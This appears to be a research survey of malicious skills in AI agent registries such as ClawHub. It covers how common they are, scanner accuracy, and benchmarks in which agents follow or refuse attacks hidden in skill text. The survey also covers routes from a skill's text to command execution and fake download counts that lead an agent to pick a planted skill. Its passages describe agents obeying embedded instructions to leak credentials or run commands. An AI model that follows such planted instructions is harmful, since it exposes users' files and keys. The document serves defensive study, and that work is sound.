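Other estimates fall between the two. *MalSkills* (2026) reports searching roughly 150,000 skills from seven registries. The security company ESET examined about 900,000, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) covers a smaller sample and counts critical security issues, which may not be malicious.

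| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks | Malicious payload | About 17% |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February | Judged malicious by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, updated | Over 10,700 on ClawHub, mid-February | Judged malicious | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| ESET, cited by Expert Insights | About 900,000, first half of 2026 | "Directly malicious" | Over 3,000 (about 0.33%) |
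| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | Flagged by software and confirmed by reviewers | 400 (about 0.27%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries, January | Suspicious when run and confirmed by two reviewers | 157 (0.16%) |
| Snyk's *Technical Report* | 3,984 from ClawHub and skills.sh | At least one critical issue | 13.4% |

Koi's first estimate is about 75 times that of Liu and colleagues. Most of this difference probably comes from where they looked. Liu and colleagues searched skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which list skills from public GitHub repositories. They did not include ClawHub, a small registry where a single campaign accounted for nearly 12% of the skills. Leaving out that campaign's 335 skills reduces Koi's count to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%. Adding the same number to Liu and colleagues' much larger sample would raise their rate to only about 0.5%.

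Large campaigns affect the other figures too, because a rate per skill depends heavily on how many copies a few attackers upload. Without the publisher who imitated 85 brands, Liu and colleagues' rate would fall by more than half. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concludes that they reflect a few large campaigns.

The date also matters. Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, shortly before Koi's audit. By mid-February, Koi's count had more than doubled, but the rate had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because ClawHub had grown even faster.

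Both teams tried to count deliberate abuse, but Liu and colleagues explain their definition and standard of proof in more detail. They excluded accidental bugs and narrowed the sample in stages:

1. They searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and kept 4,287.
2. They ran those skills in isolated containers with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

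Registry maintainers later removed all 157 skills. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent validation, although a maintainer might remove a reported skill just as a precaution.

The strict process could have missed attacks. Each tested skill ran for at most 60 seconds, and the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills without a suspicious pattern. When they reviewed 413 of the skills they had tested but not confirmed as malicious, about 2% were attacks they had missed, which suggests around 80 more in the whole group. Another 93% contained "dormant triggers" that didn't activate during the test. The paper doesn't make clear how many of these were malicious. If all of them were, the share of malicious skills would be about 4% instead of 0.16%, though that seems unlikely.

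The table's large-sample rates for confirmed or "directly malicious" skills are between about one in 600 and one in 300. Koi's audit falls in the same range when ClawHavoc is excluded. This range is a reasonable rough estimate for registries without a large active campaign, but it isn't the chance that a given download is malicious. Attackers choose popular subjects, advertise, and imitate well-known skills, so users may encounter malicious skills more often than the rates suggest.

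### How many warnings are false alarms?

Automatic scanners produce much higher figures. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and compared several scanners. On ClawHub, the scanners flagged between 16.7% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. The three scanners that Skills.sh uses flagged between 3.8% and 13.8%.

The scanners also disagreed about which skills were suspicious. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and together they flagged 8,402. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five.

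Many warnings may come from judging a skill without looking at the project it belongs to. For example, sending an access key to an outside address makes sense in a project that connects to an online accounting service, but less sense in one that edits photographs.

To test this idea, Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that two scanners had both rated as high risk and had a language model compare them with their GitHub repositories. The model judged whether each skill fitted the project's documentation and code, and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

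That percentage applies only to skills that scanners had already flagged, and requiring the two scanners to agree was a strict condition. It also excludes ClawHub, the registry with the best-documented large campaign, because its skills had no linked GitHub repository to examine.

The result suggests that most scanner warnings are false alarms, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 cases are safe. The model received at most three code files from each repository and at most 100 lines of each, so it could have missed a short malicious passage elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found a presentation skill that copied a legitimate one almost exactly but added three lines that led the agent to upload the user's files. Such a copy could closely match the rest of its repository.

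As a check, two researchers reviewed a random sample of 20 flagged repositories and judged all 18 that were still online to be benign. But the sample is so small that, at 95% confidence, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could be malicious.

### Do agents notice?

An agent that loads a malicious skill may recognise the harm and refuse, read a harmful instruction and comply, or cause harm without seeing it. If invoice-reader's SKILL.md contained an instruction to send the user's access keys to a stranger, the agent could object. But the transfer happens inside the Python script, so an agent that runs the script without reading it sees only the totals.

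Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested eight models on 91 tasks with malicious skills and 50 with harmless ones. In each task, the user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a document or preparing a report. Ten of the 91 tasks use popular skills from ClawHub that are malicious or unsafe. For the other 81, the researchers added an attack to a popular harmless skill.

The agents worked in a sandbox with fake credentials and destinations. For each task, the researchers decided in advance what would prove that the attack had succeeded, such as a changed file or an attempted network request. They counted a refusal only if the agent reached the malicious part and explicitly stopped or contained it, so an agent that never reached the attack got no credit.

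Every model ran with a basic set of tools, and some also ran inside a full agent program:

| Model and setup | Attack succeeded | Agent refused | No attack, but no refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, basic tools | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, basic tools | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 31 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku, basic tools | 27 | 1 | 7 | 56 |
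| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic tools | 17 | 30 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 2 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview, basic tools | 48 | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| GLM 5.1, basic tools | 73 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, basic tools | 58 | 1 | 32 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6, basic tools | 75 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The table omits two sets of results for OpenClaw. Zhuang and colleagues warn that these runs were unstable, and the published counts add up to 100, although there were only 91 tasks.

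Most models rarely refused. Sonnet 4.6 was the clear exception, with 56 refusals in Claude Code, but the attack still succeeded there in 33 of the 91 tasks. A low success count can also be misleading. GPT-5.4-mini with basic tools avoided 48 attacks without refusing any of them. In Codex CLI, it reached more of the attacks, and they succeeded more often.

Sonnet refused in 30 runs with basic tools and 56 in Claude Code, so Zhuang and colleagues credit Claude Code with more active defence. Successful attacks on Sonnet also rose, from 17 to 33. Among runs that ended in a refusal or a successful attack, Sonnet refused in 64% with basic tools and 63% in Claude Code. Claude Code seems to have exposed Sonnet to more attacks without changing how likely it was to refuse them, although the tasks Sonnet reached may not have been equally difficult in the two setups.

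Caution didn't have to make the agents less useful. Sonnet refused 5 of the 50 harmless tasks with basic tools, but none in Claude Code.

*AgentTrap* gives the same label to an agent that reads a harmful instruction and follows it and to one that runs a script without knowing what is inside, so the results don't show how many successful attacks the agent failed to see. The paper reports that models often treated harmful steps as part of the normal work. Attacks on settings, system files and MCP connections were especially successful, probably because legitimate skills often ask an agent to set things up. Agents were better at spotting hidden text and crude attempts to override their instructions.

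None of these models is among the strongest available now, and Sonnet's results suggest that models can differ greatly. The 91 tasks also cover many kinds of attack fairly evenly, while real attackers concentrate on a few. The success rates therefore don't estimate how often agents fall for malicious skills in ordinary use.

### From a line of text to a sensitive operation

Besides relying on the model to refuse, an agent program could check what a skill's text leads the model to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, examined whether 11 open-source agent programs do this. They first traced 1,566 routes through the programs' code from a skill's content to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file.

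They then had a language model write a plausible skill for each route and placed a unique marker in it. If the marker later appeared in the input to a sensitive operation, text from the skill must have got there. They confirmed a route only if it met three conditions:

```
confirmed = the agent performed the operation
            AND the operation's input contained the marker
            AND the program followed the traced route
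```

For every confirmed route, the researchers also checked for a visible effect, such as a disclosed file or a request to a server they controlled. They found 104 working routes, with at least one in each program. Forty-nine could be used to run commands, 27 to disclose files, 22 to change files, and the other six to make network requests or run code.

Acting on a skill's text is part of what agents are supposed to do. A skill for publishing a website, for example, has to tell the agent which commands to run. Many of the test commands were also harmless, so the agent had little reason to refuse. The study therefore doesn't measure whether agents recognise malice, but it does show that, in these cases, the agent programs had no effective check between a stranger's text and a sensitive operation.

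The main tests used permissive settings with nobody present to approve actions. When the researchers switched to the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 routes they could retest still worked. In some cases the program never checked its approval rules, and in others the rules didn't cover the operation.

The researchers also removed the metadata from each skill and gave the agent the remaining text as an ordinary user message. Only 33 of the 104 routes then worked. The failures occurred because the agent took a different route or supplied different inputs, not because it refused. The researchers attribute the lower success rate to how agent programs present skills. OpenClaw, for instance, instructs the model to read a matching skill and follow it.

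This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers chose the 104 cases because each had already worked as an installed skill, sometimes after several rounds of rewriting, and they didn't rerun the installed versions. Agents behave somewhat differently from run to run, so some of the cases might have failed if rerun as skills. All 11 programs used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the results may differ with other models.

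Wang and colleagues installed 633 real skills and ran them 2,963 times across the compatible agents. In 743 runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation along one of the routes they studied. The text may have been a reasonable command or file name, so this doesn't make the skills malicious. But with small edits, the researchers turned 15 of the skills into working attacks, whose results included stolen credentials and remote control of the machine. An attacker who took over a popular skill might therefore need to change very little of it.

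## Why do unreliable declarations persist?

When agents choose skills by their descriptions, skill authors can have little reason to admit a skill's limits or fix them. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that economists have known about this problem for decades. The paper is about agents that advertise their abilities to one another, but most of its argument also applies to skills.

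### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In the standard example, half the used cars on sale are good ones that buyers value at $10,000, and half are bad ones, or "lemons", that they value at $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they withdraw. Buyers then realise that only lemons are left and offer $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though buyers would have paid $8,000 for one they knew to be good.

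On a skill registry, the description plays the same role as the car seller's assurances. It is free to write, so someone publishing a bad skill can copy the description of a good one. Mittal proves that, under these conditions, no wording can distinguish good skills from bad ones, because every author would adopt any phrase that earned more trust. Sensible users would therefore give all such skills the same average trust, and authors who put work into making their skills reliable would get nothing extra for it. Some would stop doing that work, and others might leave the registry.

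Mittal illustrates this with a simulation in which half of the providers start out investing in reliability, but within a few rounds almost none do. The simulation involves no real agents and follows the model's rules, so it can't show that this happens on an actual registry.

### When does a test deter overclaiming?

One way out is a test that costs more to pass with a bad skill than with a good one. Mittal's condition uses these symbols:

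- B_H is the author's benefit when users believe the skill is reliable.
- B_L is the author's benefit when users believe it is unreliable.
- g is the gain from passing as reliable, B_H − B_L.
- c_H is what the author of a reliable skill pays to pass the test.
- c is the extra amount that the author of an unreliable skill must pay to pass it.

The test separates good skills from bad ones if both of these hold:

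```
c_H ≤ g          (worth passing with a reliable skill)
c > g − c_H      (not worth faking with an unreliable one)
```

If a reliable skill passes for free, c_H is zero and the condition becomes c > g.

Suppose B_H is $500 and B_L is $200, so g is $300. One registry always tests invoice skills on the same published invoices, so a dishonest author can cheaply store the answers in the script. Another uses new invoices each time, so cheating requires paying someone to read them by hand.

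| | Same invoices | New invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from passing as reliable (g) | $300 | $300 |
| Cost with a reliable skill (c_H) | $50 | $50 |
| Extra cost of faking (c) | $100 | $400 |
| Net gain with a reliable skill | $250 | $250 |
| Net gain from overclaiming | $150 | −$150 |

Overclaiming is profitable on the first registry but not on the second. Raising the price of the test for everyone wouldn't have the same effect, because honest authors wouldn't take the test either if c_H were $350.

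Mittal also counts damage to reputation as part of c, because an author whom users catch overclaiming loses the extra benefit in later rounds. This probably overstates the deterrent. If getting caught only returns the author to $200, the author then earns as much as an honest one and keeps the earlier gains. Reputation works better on authors whose skills are good but who might be tempted to let them decline. It also requires lasting identities, since an author who can open a new account may have little to lose.

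### Sincere overclaiming and other assumptions

Overclaiming doesn't have to be dishonest. Mittal gives the example of an agent that runs on a small, cheap model and summarises a contract in fluent legal prose, but mixes up which party must compensate the other. The agent reports no doubt, and the agent that delegated the work puts the wrong summary into the final document. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong".

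This does not fit well with the proof's assumption that providers know their own quality. An author who believes that invoice-reader handles scans expects to pass the test for $50, so the cost of faking does not deter them. The test could still reveal that the skill fails on scans, but only if it included them.

The model also assumes that users discount claims that anyone could make. Language models don't seem to do this reliably, since boasts strongly swayed them in Faghih and colleagues' experiments. Honest authors may therefore get less than the average trust the model predicts.

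Other assumptions are probably too pessimistic. In the model, authors benefit from reliability only if other people notice it, but an author who uses invoice-reader at work benefits from correct totals anyway. Users can also abandon a skill after a visible failure. The unreliable skills that remain may still be useful, since Fan and colleagues found that even flawed skills usually work better than having none. Nobody appears to have measured whether the average skill on a registry gets worse over time, which would be the most direct test of the theory.

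### Are authors just careless?

A simpler explanation is that authors write the metadata once and forget about it. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues' classifier, which attributed 81.1% of deviations to oversight. But outdated metadata can't be the whole explanation. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that only 41% of ClawHub listings had more than one version in June. The rest had no later release for their descriptions to fall behind.

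Wu and colleagues found a mismatch in 91% of skills. Even if every skill with several versions had a mismatch, about half of all skills would still have one in their only version. This suggests that many authors got the declaration wrong the first time, though the calculation is rough because the two samples come from different months and the 91% is uncertain.

Mobile apps offer some evidence of how unreliable declarations persist. Apple and Google ask developers to fill in privacy labels that state what data their apps collect. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), the developer of an app with over 100 million downloads said they had declared the data collected by its advertising code, but the published label listed none. Another developer had left one box unticked, so the form was unfinished.

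Developers also seem to know their own code better than the third-party code they use. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) examined apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset and found that 63.1% of label violations were omissions. False denials of data collection were much less common for data that developers collected themselves than for data that third-party components collected.

Carelessness and incentives can also work together. An author who gains nothing from accurate metadata has little reason to spend an afternoon on it. The two explanations do make different predictions, though:

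| Evidence | If carelessness dominates | If incentives dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Both ways | Authors overstate ability and understate access |
| Location of errors | Spread across all fields | Concentrated in text that affects selection |
| Authors get a free, accurate draft based on their code | Most publish it | Many put the flattering claims back |

The evidence on direction is mixed. Meng and colleagues found far more unkept promises than undisclosed behaviours, which fits the incentive explanation better. But Pandey and colleagues found that authors often listed file access their skills didn't need, and it's hard to see what they gained. The experiment in the last row would be more informative, but no one seems to have tried it.

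A single case rarely shows why a declaration is unreliable. ClawHub's audit of a skill called Clawhub Top found that its scripts don't implement the daily Telegram notification its author promises. The author may have planned to add the feature later, or may have promised it to attract users.

### Downloads, stars and publisher names

Users who can't verify a skill's description often rely on the skill's popularity instead, which attackers have faked on ClawHub more than once. When OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly pushed a skill's download count above 4,000 by requesting the same file in a loop. The Stack reported that the skill, a deliberately harmless backdoor, reached the top of the chart and that developers in seven countries downloaded it.

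By March 2026, ClawHub limited the rate of requests and counted at most one download per user per hour. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the company's researchers got around these limits. ClawHub's developers had accidentally left an internal function open to the public, so anyone could call it to raise a skill's download count. The researchers requested more than 20,000 fake downloads for a calendar and email skill that sent them each user's name and network domain. The skill rose to first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days. When the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for the job, it picked theirs and cited the skill's high score.

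OpenClaw fixed the flaw within a day of the report. Silverfort sells security products and promoted one in the same post. The 3,900 runs could also have come from far fewer users. Still, the demonstration shows that a fake count can attract real users. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers behind ClawHavoc also inflated their downloads and ratings.

A publisher's name can be more useful if it comes with a history. The same paper cites an analysis that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Anyone who recognised that account could have avoided hundreds of bad skills. But under ClawHub's one-week rule for new accounts, a banned publisher could soon start again. Many honest publishers also have little history to judge. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, each ClawHub publisher had 1.7 listings on average, though some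 probably had others outside the sample.

### What ClawHub's records can show

Reputation takes time to build, and ClawHub has grown quickly. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed the registry as it stood on 20 March 2026 and counted 33,399 listings. By 22 June there were 65,175, an increase of 95%. Authors had created 63% of the June listings in March and April. New listings then fell sharply in May.

ClawHub records who owns 99.8% of the listings and has an automated review status for 99.5%. User feedback is much rarer:

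| Record in June | Result |
|---|---|
| Median downloads per listing | 515 |
| Downloads that went to the top 10% of listings | 46.9% |
| Listings with at least one comment | 1.7% |
| Listings with neither a star nor a comment | 77.9% |

Half the listings had at least 515 downloads, so many people or programs must have downloaded skills without leaving any public sign of whether the skills worked. The lack of feedback extends beyond simple skills. Among the readable skills with no stars or comments, 84% contained text suggesting at least one sensitive ability, such as using the network or running shell commands. Xiong and Zhang searched for these abilities in declared metadata fields first, then in the rest of the text. The declared fields supplied only 450 of 153,986 matches. They haven't measured the search's accuracy, and a match doesn't mean the skill uses the ability.

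None of the seven simple features tested, including downloads, stars and number of versions, was consistently associated with a skill remaining listed. In the March sample, skills that stayed had fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in the June sample they had more. Almost 98% of the June listings were still there in July, so there were few disappearances to explain. The result is a reason not to build a permanent trust score from these features, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated to quality, because staying listed doesn't mean a skill works well.

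The review status has problems too. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked. Without seeing the scanners' results, two reviewers decided which of 180 skills deserved a closer look. Depending on the scanner, 22% to 61% of the skills they selected had received a warning. These rates apply to a pool of just 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

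The public repository containing ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible after March, and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments. Without old versions of the files, researchers will find it harder to tell whether a description was wrong from the start through carelessness or became wrong later through neglect.

### Lessons from mobile apps

Researchers faced a similar problem with Android apps. Android developers must request permissions for sensitive functions, but a user may not know why the developer requested them. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) presents a program that finds sentences in an app's description that explain a permission. For example, an offer to share exercises with friends by email would explain access to the address book.

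Pandita and colleagues tested the program on 581 app descriptions and three permissions: contacts, calendars and audio recording. On average, 82.8% of the sentences it picked were relevant, and it found 81.5% of all the relevant sentences. A keyword search found about as many but made far more mistakes, such as treating "contact me" as a reference to the address book. The program didn't check whether the explanations were true. They assumed that a strange claim would look out of place to readers.

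In *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (2014), Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues looked at the code as well. Their program, CHABADA, sorted 22,521 apps into groups with similar descriptions and looked for unusual uses of sensitive functions within each group. One outlier was a London restaurant guide whose description didn't mention that it sent the phone's identifying details and location to an advertising service.

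The researchers examined the 160 strongest outliers by hand and judged 26% malicious, 13% dubious and 61% benign. In a separate test, CHABADA flagged 56% of known malicious apps and 16% of harmless ones. If a similar check worked equally well on skills and one skill in 300 were malicious, only about 1% of its warnings would be correct.

Comparing an app with similar apps also fails when most of them misbehave, because a well-behaved app can then look anomalous. So many apps in the "money" group collected data for advertisers that CHABADA flagged two poker games for not doing so.

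Privacy labels replaced free text with a standard form, but developers still filled it in themselves, and the form evidently didn't ensure accurate answers. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites a study that compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with what the apps did and found that 67% of the labels were inconsistent, mostly because they were incomplete.

Android permissions tend to have the opposite error, which is declaring too much. An app can't use a protected function unless its developer requests the permission, so a developer who forgets one soon finds that the app doesn't work. Requesting unnecessary permissions doesn't break the app, and Gorla and colleagues cite studies in which almost 30% of apps requested more permissions than they used. Errors seem to persist where they don't break anything, and a skill with ambient authority works just as well when its author leaves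 network access out of the description.

### When the description is also an instruction

An app's description is written for people and has no effect on what the app does. If the developer of the London guide had rewritten its description, the app would have sent out the same data. A skill's text, however, affects what the agent does, because the agent reads it when choosing a skill and then follows it.

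In the lemons model, a car seller's false claim works only if buyers believe it, and they learn not to. But a dishonest skill author can also order the agent to use the skill for every question, as in the messaging skill that Wu and colleagues found. The agent might obey without forming any view of the skill's quality.

It also weakens the safeguard that Pandita and colleagues relied on. A person might be suspicious of an invoice skill whose author asks for access keys, but an agent may treat the request as a normal step in the task, and the user may never open the file.

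Correcting a skill's text is also riskier than correcting an app's privacy label, because editing a skill's instructions can change what the agent does, whereas fixing a label leaves the app unchanged. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, repairing a single error sometimes made an agent do worse. Anyone who corrects a skill's declaration may therefore need to test the skill again.

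## What can be verified before a skill is installed?

Before listing invoice-reader, a registry could scan the skill's files for signs of harm, compare them with the metadata, require a signature, or have someone test the skill on real invoices. Each check tests for something different, so a skill that passes one may still fail another.

### ClawHub's review pipeline

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe ClawHub's review process as it stood on 31 May 2026 and report its results for 67,453 skills, nearly everything then public on the registry. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. The process has five steps:

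1. An author uploads a skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it.
3. A program called ClawScan gives the scanners' results to a language model, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. The model's verdict is clean, suspicious or malicious.
4. ClawScan also produces a skill card, which documents the skill for users.
5. ClawHub signs the skill. This step was only a proposal in May.

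| Scanner | What it examines | What a clean result means | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | The services didn't recognise a known threat | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Text and code | No match with a list of risky patterns, such as exposed passwords | 6.6% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata, partly with a language model | No notable risk in the access the skill involves or how the author describes it | 48.7% |

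ClawScan rated 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it. SkillSpector had flagged about a third of the skills that ClawScan rated clean. One of these copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the login from an app the user already has. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, but its author openly explains what it does, so both results seem reasonable.

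ClawScan's verdict combines several judgements. It labelled one browser skill malicious because its author openly promoted it for getting around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The declaration was accurate, but the registry's operators didn't want to distribute the skill. ClawScan labelled a skill for controlling Roku devices, by a known OpenClaw maintainer, suspicious because the maintainer hadn't properly disclosed that the skill also accepted commands through Telegram.

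None of these checks tests competence, so a clean result tells the user nothing about whether invoice-reader can handle scans.

### Do scanners disagree because they are wrong?

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, but all three flagged only 468, which is 0.69% of all skills and 1.3% of those flagged. Koc and colleagues also measured the overlap between each pair of scanners by dividing the number of skills both flagged by the number at least one of them flagged. The overlap never exceeded 10.4%.

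This sounds like almost complete disagreement, but SkillSpector flags so many skills that its overlap with the other scanners can't be high. Static analysis flagged 4,434 skills and SkillSpector 32,856. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every one of the 4,434, the overlap would have been only 13%. The last column gives this upper limit for each pair, calculated from the published counts:

| Pair | Flagged by both | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
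|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 16% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 85% |

SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills but 79% of those that static analysis flagged, so these two scanners agree more than you would expect from the 10.4%. VirusTotal and static analysis, however, flag mostly different skills.

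Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills, while SkillSpector flagged only 14. Among suspicious skills, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. This pattern is consistent with VirusTotal finding malware and SkillSpector finding excessive or poorly disclosed access.

However, ClawScan's model saw the scanners' results before giving its verdict. If the model treats an antivirus warning as strong evidence of malice, VirusTotal's warnings will match the malicious verdicts even when the antivirus services are wrong. Different targets also don't explain why 1,847 of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged got a clean verdict. Each of those was either a false alarm or malware that ClawScan missed. Koc and colleagues didn't release human labels with this version of the data, so nobody can tell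 from it how often each scanner is wrong.

The results are still a good reason not to rely on a single scanner. Passing all three doesn't prove that a skill is safe either, because researchers have gotten harmful skills past scanners of this kind.

### Detecting malice from a mismatch

A scanner can also use the declaration as evidence. Wu and colleagues measured the OpenClaw registry by comparing skills' declared and actual capabilities, and they built a malicious-skill detector on the same comparison. A language model receives the skill and the comparison results and labels the skill safe or malicious. A fixed rule overrides a "safe" label if the evidence is serious enough, such as code that sends out the computer's environment variables in bulk. The detector would therefore probably catch invoice-reader.

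The rule changed the outcome for one real skill, a presentation editor whose metadata declared only file access but whose code gave an outsider control of the machine. Two different models classified it as safe, and the rule overrode them.

The researchers tested the detector on 404 malicious and 502 harmless skills. They summarised the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines two measures:

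```
recall    = malicious skills flagged / all malicious skills
precision = malicious skills flagged / all skills flagged
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 is high only if both measures are high. A detector that flagged all 906 skills would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.45, for an F1 of 0.62. Wu and colleagues' detector scored 0.949, but its performance varied greatly between parts of the test:

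| Part of the test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real malicious skills | 28 of 44 | 10 of 410 | 0.68 |
| Generated attacks | 347 of 360 | 1 of 92 | 0.98 |
| Total | 375 of 404 | 11 of 502 | 0.949 |

Wu and colleagues generated 89% of the malicious skills themselves, using methods from two other benchmarks, so the headline score mostly reflects synthetic attacks. The 0.68 is more relevant to a registry but less certain. The researchers started from the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed, but could retrieve only 56. They dropped 12 of those after running and reading them and finding nothing malicious. That left only 44 skills, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 76%.

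The comparison seems to help. The same language model, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 14 of the 44 when it read each skill once without the extra evidence. A rule-based scanner from Cisco found 17 but also flagged 68 harmless skills. The choice of model may matter too, since the detector caught 38 of the 44 in an earlier run with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wu and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to rank the models.

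### How often would a warning be right?

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious. On the real skills in Wu and colleagues' test, the detector had a recall of 0.64 and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag 64 of the malicious skills and about 241 of the 9,900 harmless ones:

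```
share of warnings that are right = 64 / (64 + 241) ≈ 21%
```

Using the false-positive rate for the whole test, 2.2%, gives about 218 false alarms, and 23% of the warnings would be right. The result depends much more on how common malicious skills are:

| Malicious skills per 10,000 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Malicious share of skills that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
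| 33 (about one in 300) | 21 | 243 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 64 | 241 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 1,190 (the rate Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc) | 757 | 215 | 78% | 4.8% |

The detector is still useful when 1% of skills are malicious. A reviewer could find 64 malicious skills by examining the 305 flagged ones instead of all 10,000. But publicly labelling all 305 as malicious would be unfair to most of their developers. A pass lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to about 0.4%, which is an improvement but far from the near-certainty a green tick might suggest.

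### Labels confirmed by running the skill

A detector's score is only as reliable as the test labels. *MalSkillBench* is an attempt to provide better ones. It contains 3,944 malicious skills, including 3,214 that the researchers generated with a language model and then ran in a sandbox while recording the agent's actions. They kept a generated skill only if the record contained a sign of harm they had specified in advance, or if a separate model was at least 70% confident that the harmful behaviour had occurred. This excluded 543 of 3,757 candidates. Two reviewers then checked a random sample of 300 accepted skills and agreed with every label.

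Running a skill gives strong evidence when its code does something observable, such as opening a forbidden file. Attacks that consist only of instructions may do nothing observable, so their labels depend on the separate model's judgement. The researchers also counted an attack as confirmed if the agent recognised and refused it. In those cases, the label shows that the skill contains a recognisable attack, but not that the attack works.

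They didn't confirm the other labels in this way. Two reviewers read the 703 malicious skills collected from the wild, and another 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. The 4,000 "harmless" skills are popular ones that had passed ClawHub's own screening.

Of the 12 scanner configurations the researchers tested, Sentry's scanner with its language model switched on had the highest F1 (0.886). It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones. In the registry with 100 malicious skills, it would find 98 of them and raise about 2,300 false alarms, so only 4% of its warnings would be correct. Wu and colleagues' detector has a lower F1 on real skills but might well suit a registry with few reviewers better.

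VirusTotal flagged only four of the harmless skills, which probably understates its false-positive rate. ClawHub's screening includes VirusTotal, so the researchers had chosen their harmless skills partly from those VirusTotal had already cleared. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills with a clean verdict, more than 40 times the rate among the researchers' harmless skills.

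VirusTotal's recall also depended on the test set. It caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of those found in the wild, most of which delivered malware that antivirus services could recognise. A registry that tested scanners only on past attacks could therefore overestimate how well they would detect new ones.

### What a signature proves

Signing a skill links a particular set of files to whoever holds a particular key. The signer's software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the package and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The user's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of SKILL.md has changed since signing.

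A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact package. It doesn't show who that person is, so someone the user trusts must confirm that the key belongs to, say, a particular accounting firm. Signatures would then help against impersonation, because the publisher who imitated 85 brands could have signed all 85 skills, but not with the brands' keys.

If invoice-reader's author signed the skill, the signature would prove that the author published both the leak and the false promise. That might help in a later dispute, but it wouldn't protect the first users, because a signature doesn't show how a skill behaves.

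The exact version may also cover less than users expect. Many skills depend on software libraries that the user's machine downloads separately. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of their 6,309 listings declared dependencies, and 99% of these didn't specify an exact version for at least one. If invoice-reader uses whatever version of a PDF library is current, its behaviour can change while its signature remains valid. The same is true of a skill that reads instructions from an outside web page, as in AIR's demonstration.

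Someone other than the author can also sign a skill by issuing an attestation, which is a signed statement by a named party about one exact version of the skill. The cryptography is the same whatever the statement, so an attestation's value depends on what the party states. "I scanned these files on 1 October" is a much weaker claim than "I tested this script on 40 invoices and got these results".

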